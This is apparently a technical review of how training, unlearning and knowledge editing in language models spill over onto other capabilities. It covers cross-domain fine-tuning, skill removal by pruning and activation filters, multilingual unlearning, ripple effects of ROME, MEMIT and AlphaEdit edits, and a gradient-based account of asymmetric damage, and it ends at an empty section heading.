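A test of directional asymmetry needs two kinds of training that are equally strong, and this comparison comes close. Mathematics and code training each raised the score on their own target by about 23 points, but code training added 16.4 points to mathematics, while mathematics training added 5.1 to code. Each figure comes from a single training run, though the 11-point gap is large. Much of the gap may again be due to the mathematics test, because training on question answering also raised the mathematics score by 12.1 points, more than it raised the question-answering score. That could happen if, for example, training in any reasoning domain taught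 the model to finish its answers within the length limit.

Training on code does not always improve mathematics either. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) fine-tuned two small models that combine attention, which relates tokens to one another, with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. Training the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 2,000 coding examples, with LoRA in all its layers, cut its GSM8K score from 29.7% to 7.8%. Training it on general chat instead cut the score to 14.1%, or to 13.7% with LoRA placed differently. Its scores for general knowledge and science barely changed.

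The other model, Falcon-H1, lost only 2.3 points on GSM8K after code training and gained up to 10.9 points after chat training. Borobia and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture, since Qwen3.5 runs its recurrent and attention layers in sequence and Falcon-H1 runs them in parallel. But they tested only one model of each kind, so a difference in earlier training could explain the contrast just as well.

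The study could not measure the opposite effect, of mathematics training on coding, because neither model could solve more than 0.6% of the coding problems. There is also reason to doubt that training on code in particular caused the damage. When Borobia and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 on GSM8K itself, with LoRA adapters only in its recurrent layers, its GSM8K score fell by 14.8 points. If training on GSM8K can lower the score this much, almost any change to the model may lower it. The study also used a single seed and at most 256 mathematics problems.

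### Large losses after specialisation

Heavily specialised models show much larger losses. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Eight specialise in mathematics, eight in code and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. The mathematics models' average score on a competition test rose from 11.3% to 56.0%. General capabilities fell by 33.2 points on average.

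That average gives equal weight to 11 measures, and two of them raise it substantially. The nutrition models had been trained on English descriptions of meals. When asked about a meal in another language, they answered in that language 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for their parent models. They identified inputs unrelated to food 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the parent models, and one responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. Without these two measures, the average loss is about 24 points.

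The remaining losses are still serious. The coding models fell from 75.0% to 45.1% at following instructions about the format of an answer, and from 95.9% to 62.2% at answering questions in a conversation about a text. Many of the measures depend on whether a model adapts its response to the request, so the lower scores may be due more to a habit that has taken over than to lost knowledge.

As a remedy, Tang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model's answer to the parent model, which wrote the final response. This kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and closed 94.2% of the gap in general capabilities. But the parent had never lost those capabilities, so the result does not show whether the fine-tuned model had. The study also tests only one direction, since it has no models trained on instruction following and tested on mathematics.

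### The same training can help one model and hurt another

Ding and colleagues also trained a single model on the four domains in turn, first code, then mathematics, question answering and creative writing. The model scored 66.5 on mathematics after training on it, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. Yet training the original model on question answering had raised its mathematics score by 12.1 points. Similarly, training on mathematics raised the original model's code score by 5.1 points but lowered the score of the model already trained on code by 2.0.

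An interference matrix therefore applies only to a particular starting model. Almost any related training can improve a capability that developers have not yet trained, but one they have just tuned has little left to gain and more to lose. Training on all the domains together does not remove the problem. In *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did clearly worse than single-domain models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, but only slightly worse in code.

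Ding and colleagues explain the damage with a local model of the loss. Let $\theta_A$ be the parameters after training on A, and $\delta_B$ the change that later training on B makes to them. Then

$$L_A(\theta_A+\delta_B)-L_A(\theta_A)=g_A^\top\delta_B+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_B^\top\bar H_A\,\delta_B.$$

The first term uses the gradient $g_A$ of A's loss, which should be small once training on A has converged. The second uses $\bar H_A$, the curvature of that loss averaged along the path. Where the loss curves steeply, even a small step can harm performance on A. Reversing the order of training changes both the curvature and the step, so the effects in the two directions need not be equal. By contrast, the cosine between two tasks' gradients, a common measure of conflict, is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which task will be harmed more. For mathematics and question answering,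 this cosine stayed near zero throughout joint training.

To test this account, Ding and colleagues looked for the parts of the network where training on question answering had harmed mathematics. They chose units that both domains used heavily and that the later training had changed a lot, against the direction of the mathematics training. Restoring 9.8% of the units to their earlier values, with no further training, recovered 57% of the lost mathematics performance and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points.

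Direct measurements of the curvature were less clear-cut. Right after the mathematics stage, the curvature of the mathematics loss was 4.5 to 7.4 times as large along the restored direction as along random ones. By the end of training on question answering, the curvature in that direction had become negative. The formula uses the average curvature over the whole path, which these measurements at individual points cannot provide.

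A short round of mathematics training at the end of the sequence raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, almost its earlier peak, while the other three scores changed by less than a point. This fast recovery suggests that the later stages had mostly suppressed the skill rather than erased it.

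## What else is lost when a whole skill is removed?

Removing a skill such as coding from a model can leave its other abilities almost unchanged or ruin the whole model, depending on the skill and the method. Unlike a fact, which can be written as one prompt with one answer, a skill has no clear boundary, so researchers define it by a dataset. Coding, for example, is whatever the model needs to predict a collection of programs.

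### Finding what to remove

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, delete individual neurons, the units inside a layer. They mostly prune the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, rather than the attention layers. Their method, selective pruning, runs the model on a forget set and a retain set and gives each neuron $n$ the score

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n)+\epsilon},$$

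where $I$ is the neuron's average absolute activation (the size of its output) on that dataset and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1. The researchers delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, measure the activations again and repeat, because other neurons can take over the work of the deleted ones.

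Many neurons serve several skills, so deleting them does more damage than necessary. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's input on the forget set ($f$) and the retain set ($r$). When a new value $v$ looks more typical of the forget set, the method usually replaces it with

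$$v' = \mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

A value one standard deviation above the neuron's average for code thus becomes one standard deviation below its average for mathematics.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, uses the activations of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer together. It defines a box around the activations that the forget set produces, extending $\alpha$ standard deviations from the mean in every dimension. If a new query's activations fall inside the box, the model stops and returns a fixed error message. In Llama-3-8B, a box with $\alpha=15$ held nearly all the mathematics queries, and no code queries fell inside until $\alpha$ exceeded 20. The skill stays in the weights, so anyone who has them can switch the filter off, which matters if the skill is hazardous.

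*SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) instead removes a skill by training a rank-2 LoRA update to reduce the gap in log-probability between a correct answer and a wrong one. A second term in the loss penalises any effect of the update on general text, and two more keep the update small and sparse.

### Clean and costly removals

With selective pruning, removing the last part of a skill does more damage to other abilities than removing the first. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to remove about 35% of its accuracy in predicting code, it lost 5% of its accuracy on general text. When they removed 80%, it lost 20%. The first stage removed about seven points of code accuracy for every point lost on text, and the next stage removed only about three. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text.

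Key Space Detection seems to do much less damage to other abilities. Li and colleagues used it to remove mathematics and Python skills together from Llama-3-70B. The score on GSM8K fell from 47.5% to 8.1%, and the score on MBPP, a set of Python problems, fell from 61.1% to 0.5%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.8%. But MMLU includes questions on mathematics and computer science, so the filter may detect the style of the two benchmarks rather than the skills they test.

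SCALPEL has the broadest test, in which Fu and colleagues removed 24 skills one at a time from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured accuracy on the target skill, the average score on all 24 skills, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 11 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

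| Skill removed | Target accuracy (%) | Perplexity afterwards | Average over all skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 → 0.0 | 11.11 | 51.6 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 → 19.4 | 11.21 | 48.0 |
| Translation | 82.5 → 57.5 | 11.05 | 51.3 |
| Common sense | 94.9 → 56.4 | 12.42 | 37.9 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 → 0.0 | 13.56 | 41.3 |
| Summarization | 23.5 → 0.0 | 11.74 | 48.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 → 24.1 | 17.18 | 42.6 |
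| Memory and context | 75.0 → 41.7 | 18.01 | 42.2 |
| Language generation | 100.0 → 77.8 | 50.60 | 41.5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 → 75.0 | 11.04 | 51.9 |

*Selected removals from Fu and colleagues. The original model had a perplexity of 11.12 and an average score of 49.7%.*

Removing mathematics, moral reasoning, logical reasoning, temporal reasoning or translation lowered the score on the targeted skill by at least 20 points and raised perplexity by less than 0.3. Five other removals changed the target score by less than 5 points. One of these, language understanding, lowered its target score by only 3.3 points but raised perplexity by 2.43, about as much as removing dialogue did. Spatial reasoning, also among the five, was the only target whose score improved, but its gain of 2.5 points is probably a single question, since the test sets have only a few dozen questions each.

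Perplexity also doesn't reflect all of the damage. Removing common sense raised perplexity by only 1.30 but lowered the average score across all skills by 11.8 points, the largest drop in the study.

Even the cleanest removal may not have erased the skill. In the main experiments, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model prefers the correct answer to one wrong answer, so a model with no knowledge of mathematics should score about 50%. If the table uses the same measure, a score of 0% suggests that the model learned to prefer wrong answers. The training loss, as the paper writes it, keeps falling after the gap between the two answers has passed zero, so it rewards a preference for the wrong answer.

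Fu and colleagues argue that skills involving a lot of text generation, such as dialogue, are harder to isolate because they rely on broad, shared circuitry. The figures support this only in part. Removing language generation raised perplexity by far the most, and excluding it lowers the average rise from 2.78 to 1.18. But removing summarization raised perplexity by just 0.62, while removing reading comprehension or memory, which are less obviously about generation, raised it more than removing dialogue did. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, so some of the rise after removing language generation is damage to the target skill rather than collateral damage. Fu and colleagues did not test the shared circuitry directly.

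What else is lost depends on the removal method as well as the skill. Another SCALPEL test measures whether a model can identify who receives an object in sentences such as "Alice gave a book to". SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. Adding noise to components chosen by a simpler method, comparing average activations, lowered accuracy by 18 points and raised perplexity to 210. SCALPEL had an advantage because only its training explicitly protected general text.

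The study cannot show directional asymmetry because it gives only an average for the other skills, not, for example, the effect of removing mathematics on logical reasoning or the reverse. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* also gives only one direction, the effect of removing mathematics on other abilities. Disabling five of more than a thousand attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, made mathematical performance collapse but left general knowledge and fluent text intact.

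### Removing code, and removing everything but code

*LLM Modularity*, an earlier report on selective pruning, tested removing code ability while keeping general text ability, and then the reverse. It plots accuracy on one against accuracy on the other as pruning proceeds and measures the area under the curve. An area of 1 means both abilities fell together. An area of 2 would mean code ability disappeared before any loss on text, and an area of 0 would mean the reverse.

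Removing code gave areas of 1.4 to 1.7, and removing general text gave 0.3 to 0.7. The first range is 0.4 to 0.7 above 1 and the second is 0.3 to 0.7 below it, which is close to symmetric. However, the general text contained some code, which makes the comparison less clear. Pochinkov and Schoots also tested both directions, and they caution that even random pruning gives different results in the two directions.

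The symmetry appeared with pruning in the feed-forward layers of larger models. At every model size, pruning attention neurons was much more successful at removing code ability than at isolating it. *LLM Modularity* tentatively suggests that attention has more general functions, which code also depends on. Programs also contain English comments, so a model that can no longer predict general text can't predict code well either.

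Damage to feed-forward layers and damage to attention layers also produce different errors. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set randomly chosen weights to zero in five models of about a billion parameters and scored the output with a checklist adapted from tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the form of words. The share of responses with at least one symptom was similar, at 59.4% and 56.8%. Two removals with similar overall scores can therefore cause different problems for a user.

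The most extreme asymmetry is between code and mathematics. Li and colleagues used selective pruning to remove mathematics and keep code. When they tried the reverse, the model produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of its neurons, which would be fewer than 50 in Llama-3-8B.

They attribute the collapse to neurons that both skills share, but if sharing were the only cause, removing either skill should damage the other. A more likely explanation comes from Pochinkov and Schoots, who saw a similar collapse in Llama 2 after pruning about 1% of the feed-forward neurons. The MMLU score fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the pruning had hit a few critical neurons with very large activations. If such neurons are slightly more active on code than on mathematics, selective pruning would delete them early when the target is code and spare them when it is mathematics. The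 asymmetry would then come from where these few neurons rank in the pruning order, and would not show that mathematics depends on code.

The other two methods support this reading, since both removed code from the same models without a collapse. But Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so typical side effects may be larger than those reported.

### One language against another

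Li and colleagues also used Neuron Adjust to remove the ability to answer questions in one of seven languages. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also considerably lowered the score in at least one other language. Key Space Detection did less damage to the other languages, so the damage depends partly on the method.

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) removed facts rather than whole languages, and tested whether facts removed in one language also disappear in others. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Aya model facts about 200 invented authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of the authors in one language at a time.

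The researchers used three unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. GradDiff-KL also keeps the model's output close to the original model's. NPO is gentler and treats the unwanted answers as ones to avoid. For each language, the researchers divided the probability of the correct answers after unlearning by the probability before, so 1 means no forgetting and 0 means complete forgetting.

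| Unlearned in → tested in | GradDiff | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → French | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| French → English | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| English → Russian | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Russian → English | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| English → Indonesian | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Indonesian → English | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Farsi → Arabic | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Arabic → Farsi | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

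*Share of the original probability that remained after unlearning, selected from Farashah and colleagues.*

Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning stays largely within one language, with some spread between languages that are closely related or have a lot of training data, such as English and French. The NPO results fit this conclusion well, but with GradDiff-KL the spread was often large. For example, unlearning in Indonesian left only 6% of the original probability in English. The model had also learned every fact separately in each language. Knowledge learned mainly in English might disappear more readily from other languages.

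The spread differs between the two directions, but much of the asymmetry under GradDiff-KL probably arises because one intervention was stronger than the other. In the study's main example, English and Russian under GradDiff-KL, the spread was 0.38 one way and 0.20 the other. Both runs reduced the target facts to almost zero in their own language, which is as low as the measure goes. But the Russian run left only 56% of the original probability on the other authors' facts in Russian, while the English run left 77% in English. Under GradDiff, where these figures were almost equal (78% and 75%), the spread was 0.46 one way and 0.50 the other. The gap also nearly vanished under NPO. English and Indonesian show the same pattern.

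Farsi and Arabic are a better candidate for asymmetric interference. Unlearning in Farsi affected Arabic more than the reverse under all three methods, although unlearning was also somewhat stronger in the Farsi runs. Farashah and colleagues call the effect of Arabic on Farsi marginal, but under GradDiff-KL, unlearning in Arabic removed more than half of the original probability in Farsi.

Similarity in syntax predicted the spread best, but its correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 account for at most 16% of the variation. The similarity of two languages is the same in both directions, like the cosine between two tasks' gradients, so it cannot explain why the spread is larger in one direction than the other.

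Which run did more damage to ordinary text in the other language also depends on the scale. Unlearning in Farsi raised perplexity on English text by 1.23, while unlearning in English raised it on Farsi text by 0.63. But the Farsi run raised perplexity on Farsi text by 2.57, and the English run raised it on English text by only 0.61. Relative to the damage in its own language, the English run did about twice as much harm to the other language.

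The results for stereotypes differed from those for facts. When the researchers trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite a national stereotype, stereotyped answers became less common in all ten languages. A habit of answering "Unknown" may transfer between languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact. The model also began to give neutral answers to unrelated questions unless the loss function included an extra term to prevent this.

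## Which related facts change when one fact is edited?

Editing one fact usually changes other facts about the same subject, including many that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for about 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed. It also began to give wrong answers for about 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

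### How an editor rewrites a fact

Locate-and-edit methods treat part of a feed-forward layer as a memory that looks up values by key. When a model reads a sentence about the musician Prince, the layer computes a vector, the key $k$, at the last token of his name. A weight matrix $W$ turns the key into a value, $v = Wk$, which later layers use to answer questions about him.

Suppose an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The editor first searches for a change $r$ in the value that would make the model name the new sibling. It then looks for an update $\Delta$ to the weights such that $(W+\Delta)k \approx v + r$. MEMIT, the editor that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can do this for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For one fact and one layer, its update is

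$$\Delta = r\,k^\top (C + kk^\top)^{-1},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and makes it costly to change their values. An older editor, ROME, must store the new fact exactly, while MEMIT trades some accuracy on the new fact for less disturbance to old ones, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains.

The same formula gives the side effect on any other key $k'$:

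$$\Delta k' = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{1+k^\top C^{-1}k}\; r.$$

The numerator measures how much the two keys overlap. If the overlap between $k'$ and $k$ is 30% of the overlap of $k$ with itself, the value for $k'$ moves 30% as far as Prince's did. When the overlap is positive, the value moves in the same direction, towards the new answer. The overlap is the same whichever fact the editor changes, so any directional asymmetry at this layer must come from the size of $r$, from the denominator, or from how far each fact's value can shift before the model's answer changes.

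*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection to protect existing knowledge. It collects the keys of many facts to be preserved in a matrix $K_0$, finds the directions that those keys barely use, and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only those directions, so that $PK_0 \approx 0$. For a first, single edit, the update becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^\top P}{k^\top P k+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ limits its size. The value for a preserved key $k_0$ hardly moves, because $Pk_0 \approx 0$. In later edits, another term protects the keys of earlier ones.

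*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) points out that this protection covers only the keys in the sample. It also can't fully protect other facts about Prince. The key mainly encodes the subject, so questions about his siblings and his mother produce nearly the same key. If the projection removed that key, the editor could not change the model's answer about his siblings either.

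### Wanted and unwanted ripples

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with six tests of how editing one fact affects related facts.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Nicholas's profession |
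| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

*The RippleEdits tests applied to one edit, adapted from Cohen and colleagues. Prince founded Paisley Park Records.*

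Changes in the top four rows are wanted ripple effects, and changes in the bottom two are collateral damage. The line between them is partly a convention. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that when an edit makes two people siblings, either could take on the other's father, and the edit alone does not determine which. RippleEdits keeps Prince's mother fixed, although a model that gave him Nicholas's mother would also be consistent.

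In 2023, the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% across the tests, depending on the model and the set of edits. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, worked better. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME.

Huang and colleagues summarize the tests with two rates. Among facts that should change, the positive ripple rate is the share for which the edited model gives the correct new answer. Among facts that should stay the same, the negative ripple rate is the share that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards.

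| Editor | Positive ripple rate (%) | Negative ripple rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47 | 65.92 |
| MEMIT | 58.17 | 65.85 |
| PMET | 58.93 | 66.28 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83 | 71.19 |
| GLAME | 68.23 | 54.46 |

*Results on GPT-J from Huang and colleagues. A higher positive rate and a lower negative rate are better.*

The negative rate may understate the damage, because its denominator includes facts that the model did not know before the edit. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did best on both measures. AlphaEdit, the editor designed to protect existing knowledge, had the highest negative rate.

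### Where edits go wrong

Huang and colleagues measured three properties of the surrounding facts before editing, then divided the edits into three equal groups by each property. Preserved facts with keys close to the edited one suffered more damage, consistent with the formula for $\Delta k'$. Facts that should change were updated most successfully when their keys were moderately close. Updates could be less successful when the keys were very close and the facts needed different new answers, probably because one weight matrix cannot easily map nearly identical keys to very different values.

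Density was the clearest predictor of damage. When the keys of the preserved facts clustered tightly, the negative ripple rate was higher, without a comparable gain in wanted changes. The third property, the similarity of the facts' gradients, was associated with more wanted changes for most editors but had a weaker link to damage. These are correlations across existing facts, since no experiment varied the density or closeness of the keys.

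### Does AlphaEdit really preserve more?

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) reports a far better result for AlphaEdit. The paper compares MEMIT, AlphaEdit and its own editor, also called SUIT, on 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
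| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

*Share of correct answers, from Park and colleagues.*

AlphaEdit preserved every tested fact of the kind "Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling", while MEMIT preserved only 7.4% of them. But MEMIT may have failed more generally in this run, because its score for subject aliasing is suspiciously low. That test asks about Prince under his full name, which comes close to testing the edit itself, and Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% accuracy on it in every setting. MEMIT's preservation score was also higher in other tests. It was 100% on GPT-2 in the original study, also for well-known subjects, and 31.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

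The preservation test is also small and lenient. For well-known subjects, RippleEdits has about 50 preservation questions per 100 edits, and a model passes a question by naming any one of the remaining correct answers. The benchmark scores only edits that succeed. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits qualified, depending on the model and method, so two scores can be based on largely different sets of facts.

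AlphaEdit's perfect preservation score and its 71.19% negative ripple rate conflict less than they appear to. The facts that Huang and colleagues wanted to preserve mostly involve other relations, like Prince's mother, so the closer comparison is relation specificity, where AlphaEdit got about 40% wrong even in the SUIT table. AlphaEdit seems much better at preserving who a subject's other siblings are than at preserving other facts about that subject.

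### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a sign, visible before editing, that a change would spread. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big).$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for the related fact. A value near 1 means nearly the same parameter changes would make both answers more probable. A value near 0 means a small parameter change that makes one answer more probable would barely affect the probability of the other.

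In ROME and MEMIT edits of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, GradSim correlated with success on the four tests of wanted ripples, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Part of this correlation may come from the difference between successful and failed edits, which formed two separate clusters in the data. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and preservation or relation specificity. GradSim therefore predicts fairly well where a wanted change will spread but predicts collateral damage poorly, which fits the weaker link that Huang and colleagues found.

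When two facts have similar gradients, editing one can change the other even if the change does not follow logically. After models were edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raised it for the other. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic", was. An update that pushes related values towards the new answer, as MEMIT's does, would produce this kind of error.

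GradSim is symmetric, like the cosine between two tasks' gradients, so it cannot predict whether editing one fact affects a second more than editing the second affects the first. None of these studies tested for such an asymmetry by editing each of two related facts in turn and comparing the effects.

### Reversed and indirect facts

An edit to "A is B" often leaves "B is A" unchanged. For example, Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple" and "The chief executive of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. In the key-value picture, this is because the edit changes the value stored under Tim Cook's key, while the model answers a question about Apple's chief executive by looking up Apple's key.

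The logical generalization test includes reversed relations, such as whether Prince is now Nicholas's sibling, but mixes them with other inferences. MEMIT scored 18.8% on it in the SUIT table and 18.6% in the study by Dong and colleagues. AlphaEdit, which protects old facts, scored 21.0%, so that protection did little to spread the new fact. If editing a relation doesn't change its reverse, and editing the reverse doesn't change the original relation, both effects in the interference matrix are close to zero, so this failure is not a directional asymmetry.

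ChainEdit edits the implied facts as well as the original one. It finds rules in Wikidata, a public database of facts, including rules that link a relation to its inverse. It then prompts the model for any missing names and edits the original and implied facts together. On Llama 3, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization score from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of successful edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. A version of MEMIT that is better at handling several edits to one subject scored 61.5%, with 98.2% of edits successful. ChainEdit does not make a single edit carry over to more related facts, so facts that no rule covers can remain out of date.

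Questions that refer to the edited subject indirectly are harder still. All three editors in the SUIT table scored zero on these questions, which make up Compositionality II. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain Prince's name, and the model may identify him only after the layers that the editor changed. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found that middle and late attention layers do most to promote the new answer after a successful edit. Their method, MEGA, adjusts the model's internal representations in those layers as the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. On Llama 2, it answered 25% of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 4% for ROME. But only 82% of its edits succeeded, compared with 99% for ROME, and its relation specificity was 33%, compared with 53%.

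Huang and colleagues try to improve both kinds of ripple. Their editor, JNO, computes the new values for the edited fact and its implied neighbours together, makes smaller changes where preserved keys are close by, and rejects edits it predicts will fail. After 839 requested edits to Llama 3, JNO scored 63.8% on preservation and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 41.4% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. It also scored 72.1% on logical generalization, but every editor in this comparison received the implied facts as extra edits, so that score does not measure how far a single edit spreads.

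### Many edits in succession

Damage that is small after one edit can add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily at first, and then the model abruptly lost both its edits and its other abilities. Before that point, ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

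The effects of editing depend on the number of separate updates as well as the number of facts. When Park and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 in batches of 100, MEMIT changed 76.2% of them successfully, but when they made the same edits one at a time, it changed none. AlphaEdit still succeeded on 96.5% of the edits made one at a time, but the model kept only 16.5% of its correct answers about neighbouring facts.

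SUIT kept 71.9% under the same conditions. It removes from each key the part that most subjects share, such as the features of a proper name, so that an edit to Prince depends mainly on what distinguishes him from other subjects. For questions about neighbouring facts, the shared part accounted for 81% of AlphaEdit's change to the layer's output (measured by squared size) and 2% of SUIT's.

The measured damage in these figures depends heavily on the scoring method. After 5,000 edits, the model edited with SUIT still produced the original answer for only 19.5% of neighbouring facts, but it gave the original answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer in 83.2% of cases. The second test is looser because a fact can pass even when the model now produces some third answer.

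Suresh and Hariharan reproduced most of AlphaEdit's original results and found that its performance held up through 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Its advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and refusal behaviour, although the edits concerned only facts.

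## Why can shared parameters produce unequal damage?

One small gradient step on A changes B's loss by almost exactly as much as an equal step on B would change A's loss. Unequal damage must therefore come from the curvature of the two losses, from a difference in strength between the two interventions, or from how the test turns losses into scores.

### One small step

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at the same starting point. A step of size $\eta$ on A moves the parameters by $-\eta g_A$, and a Taylor expansion gives the effect on B:

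$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A)-L_B(\theta) = -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_A^\top H_B\,g_A+\dots$$

The dot product $g_A\cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The matrix $H_B$ describes the curvature of B's loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. Swapping the two capabilities gives

$$L_A(\theta-\eta g_B)-L_A(\theta) = -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_B^\top H_A\,g_B+\dots$$

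Only the second terms differ. Suppose the dot product is 2, the curvature products are 100 for B and 20 for A, and the step size is 0.01. The first term lowers each loss by 0.02. Curvature adds back 0.005 for B and 0.001 for A, so B's loss falls by 0.015 and A's by 0.019. With a step ten times smaller, the losses fall by 0.00195 and 0.00199, and the asymmetry almost disappears.

This symmetry can be proved for any smooth loss, including that of a large language model. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) bases its definitions of transfer and interference on it. Two examples help each other when the dot product of their gradients is positive, and harm each other when it is negative. Unlearning by gradient ascent reverses the step, which flips the sign of the first-order effect in both directions, so the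 symmetry remains. But the proof covers only small steps, and forgetting can require much larger ones. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, forgetting a fact required a parameter change about 18 times larger than any for which *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) had validated its first-order model.

Some training methods remove the first term on purpose. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes subtracting from each update its component along the stored gradients of earlier tasks. The update's dot product with those gradients is then zero, so any remaining damage is of order $\eta^2$. Projection therefore removes the symmetric part of the interference and leaves the part that can be asymmetric.

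### Unequal strength and the choice of optimiser

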